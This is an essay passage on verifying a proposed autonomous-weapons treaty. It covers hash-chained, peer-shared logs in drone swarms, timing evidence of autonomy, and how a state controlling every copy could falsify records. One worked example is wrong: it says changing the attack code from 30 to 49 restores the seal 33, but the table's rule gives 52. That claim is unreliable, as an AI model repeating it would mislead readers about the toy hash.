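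A swarm that is out of contact with its operators attacks without an order from a console at that moment. Under Gubrud and Altmann's proposed treaty, the lack of such an order would be evidence of a violation. If states decided to permit these swarms, each drone would need to seal other records instead, such as the authorisation it received before launch, its sensor data and its peers' votes.

### A short hash chain

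Sealing each record separately protects it from alteration, but a state could still hide a record if nobody outside knew it existed. A hash chain helps expose missing records by linking each new seal to the previous one, as a blockchain does.

The table uses a toy rule in place of a real hash. To calculate each new seal, the rule multiplies the previous seal by 7, adds the event's numerical code, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

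| Event in drone 4's log | Code | Calculation | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives authorisation to attack target A | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Receives drone 7's objection that A is in the forbidden zone | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| Attacks A | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

If someone deletes the objection, the last calculation becomes 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, so the final seal is 14 instead of 33. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the code for the attack from 30 to 49 would restore the 33. With a real hash such as SHA-256, finding such a substitute is practically impossible.

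But the owner of the log can delete the objection without a substitute, recalculate every later seal, and hand over a consistent log that ends in 14. An inspector can detect this only with a copy of the original 33 from another source.

### Copies held by other drones

The other drones could keep that copy. Suppose drone 4 signs its latest seal, 33, and broadcasts it, and drone 7 stores it. An inspector later receives a log from drone 4 that ends in 14 and finds the signed 33 in drone 7's memory, which proves that the two versions differ. Drone 7's log should also contain the objection it sent, which would indicate what is missing from drone 4's log.

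The broadcasts need not use much of the swarm's radio allowance, because a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes and a drone could attach it to a message it was going to send anyway. Timing matters more, because a broadcast protects only the entries made before it. If drones broadcast their seals once a minute, an owner could remove up to a minute of events from the end of a log without contradicting any copy. A better rule would require a drone to broadcast its seal just before it fires, when its log should already contain the authorisation and any objections. Jamming could prevent the broadcast, so the commander would have to decide whether an attack may proceed without it.

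A captured drone could send different seals to different neighbours, but comparing the signed copies afterwards would expose this. If drone 4 never recorded the objection, its chain would still be valid, and only drone 7's log could reveal the omission.

### Signs of autonomy from outside

An outside observer can sometimes find evidence of autonomy without access to the weapon, for example in its reaction speed. If a drone fires a tenth of a second after a target first appears, almost certainly no one looked at an image of that target and approved it.

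Investigators can also use the number and timing of attacks to work out whether people could have examined every target. Suppose 60 drones find and attack 60 separate moving targets within the same 30 seconds, and a person needs at least five seconds to examine each target. Ten operators working without a break could approve all 60. If the attacker had only four operators, they could have approved at most 24, so at least 36 targets were attacked without anyone properly examining them.

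Neither sign is conclusive. An operator may have selected fixed targets hours earlier, and observers may not know how many operators took part. A state could also slow its weapons down to make them look human-controlled, though it would lose some of the speed it wanted from autonomy. Missing communications equipment is better evidence, as with the drones without antennas that attacked Zaporizhzhia, but a person may still have chosen the exact target before launch.

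Inspectors could combine such observations with the sealed records. If a record shows that the operator approved a target 0.2 seconds after its image appeared, the operator may have pressed a button without exercising any judgement. Gubrud and Altmann also expect large-scale tests of autonomous weapons to be difficult to conceal, so other states could learn of the weapons before anyone used them in war.

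### Secrecy, wreckage and false inputs

States will not want to reveal how their weapons find targets. Gubrud and Altmann's design protects this information fairly well, because inspectors hold only hashes, which would be useless to a spy. The state can later reveal selected details of one attack without opening its other records. Secrecy is harder to maintain if drones store copies of each other's full logs, because an enemy who captures one drone has more to read. The drones would have to encrypt these copies and not carry the decryption key.

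Attack drones also tend to destroy themselves, along with their logs. Suppose nine other drones hold a destroyed drone's last seal, and each has an independent 20% chance of surviving in readable condition. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. It would be lower if the whole swarm flew into the same air defences. A surviving seal would be of little use without the record it sealed, so the drones would also have to share at least a brief account of each authorisation, objection and vote, which takes more radio time than sharing a seal.

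A sealed record can also be false from the start. If a false GPS signal made a drone record its position as outside the forbidden zone, the log would preserve the error, although other drones' records might contradict it. An operator could sit at a console and approve everything the machine proposed, or a state could stage the video. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim to create evidence that is hard to forge.

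### When one state controls every witness

The hardest case is a state that owns all ten drones, the console and the signing keys. It could collect every log after the mission, delete the objection from all of them and sign new seals. Copies held by peers protect against a drone that falsifies its log or a few dishonest officers, but not against an owner who controls every copy.

Somebody outside the state's control therefore needs a copy before the state has a reason to change it. The glass boxes should work for this if the state cannot tamper with them between inspections. In a coalition, an ally's drones could store the seals, although the ally might have its own reasons to hide an unlawful attack. The state under attack might also recover a copy from wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators did with data from a Russian drone. It has a motive to fabricate evidence, but it could not forge a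 signed seal without the attacker's keys.

None of these measures would catch weapons that a state never registered. Inspectors could examine every declared drone and find its records in order while an undeclared swarm carried out the illegal attacks. The main evidence would then be recovered wreckage and whatever could be observed from outside, and the state could refuse to answer questions about either.

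A treaty might still work without solving all of this. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers even though those agreements have no compliance measures. The landmine and cluster munition bans rely partly on a monitor run by non-governmental organisations. But records matter more for autonomous weapons, because the same drone could attack under human control one day and autonomously the next, whereas a mine leaves physical evidence of what it is. No organisation yet has the authority to collect those records.
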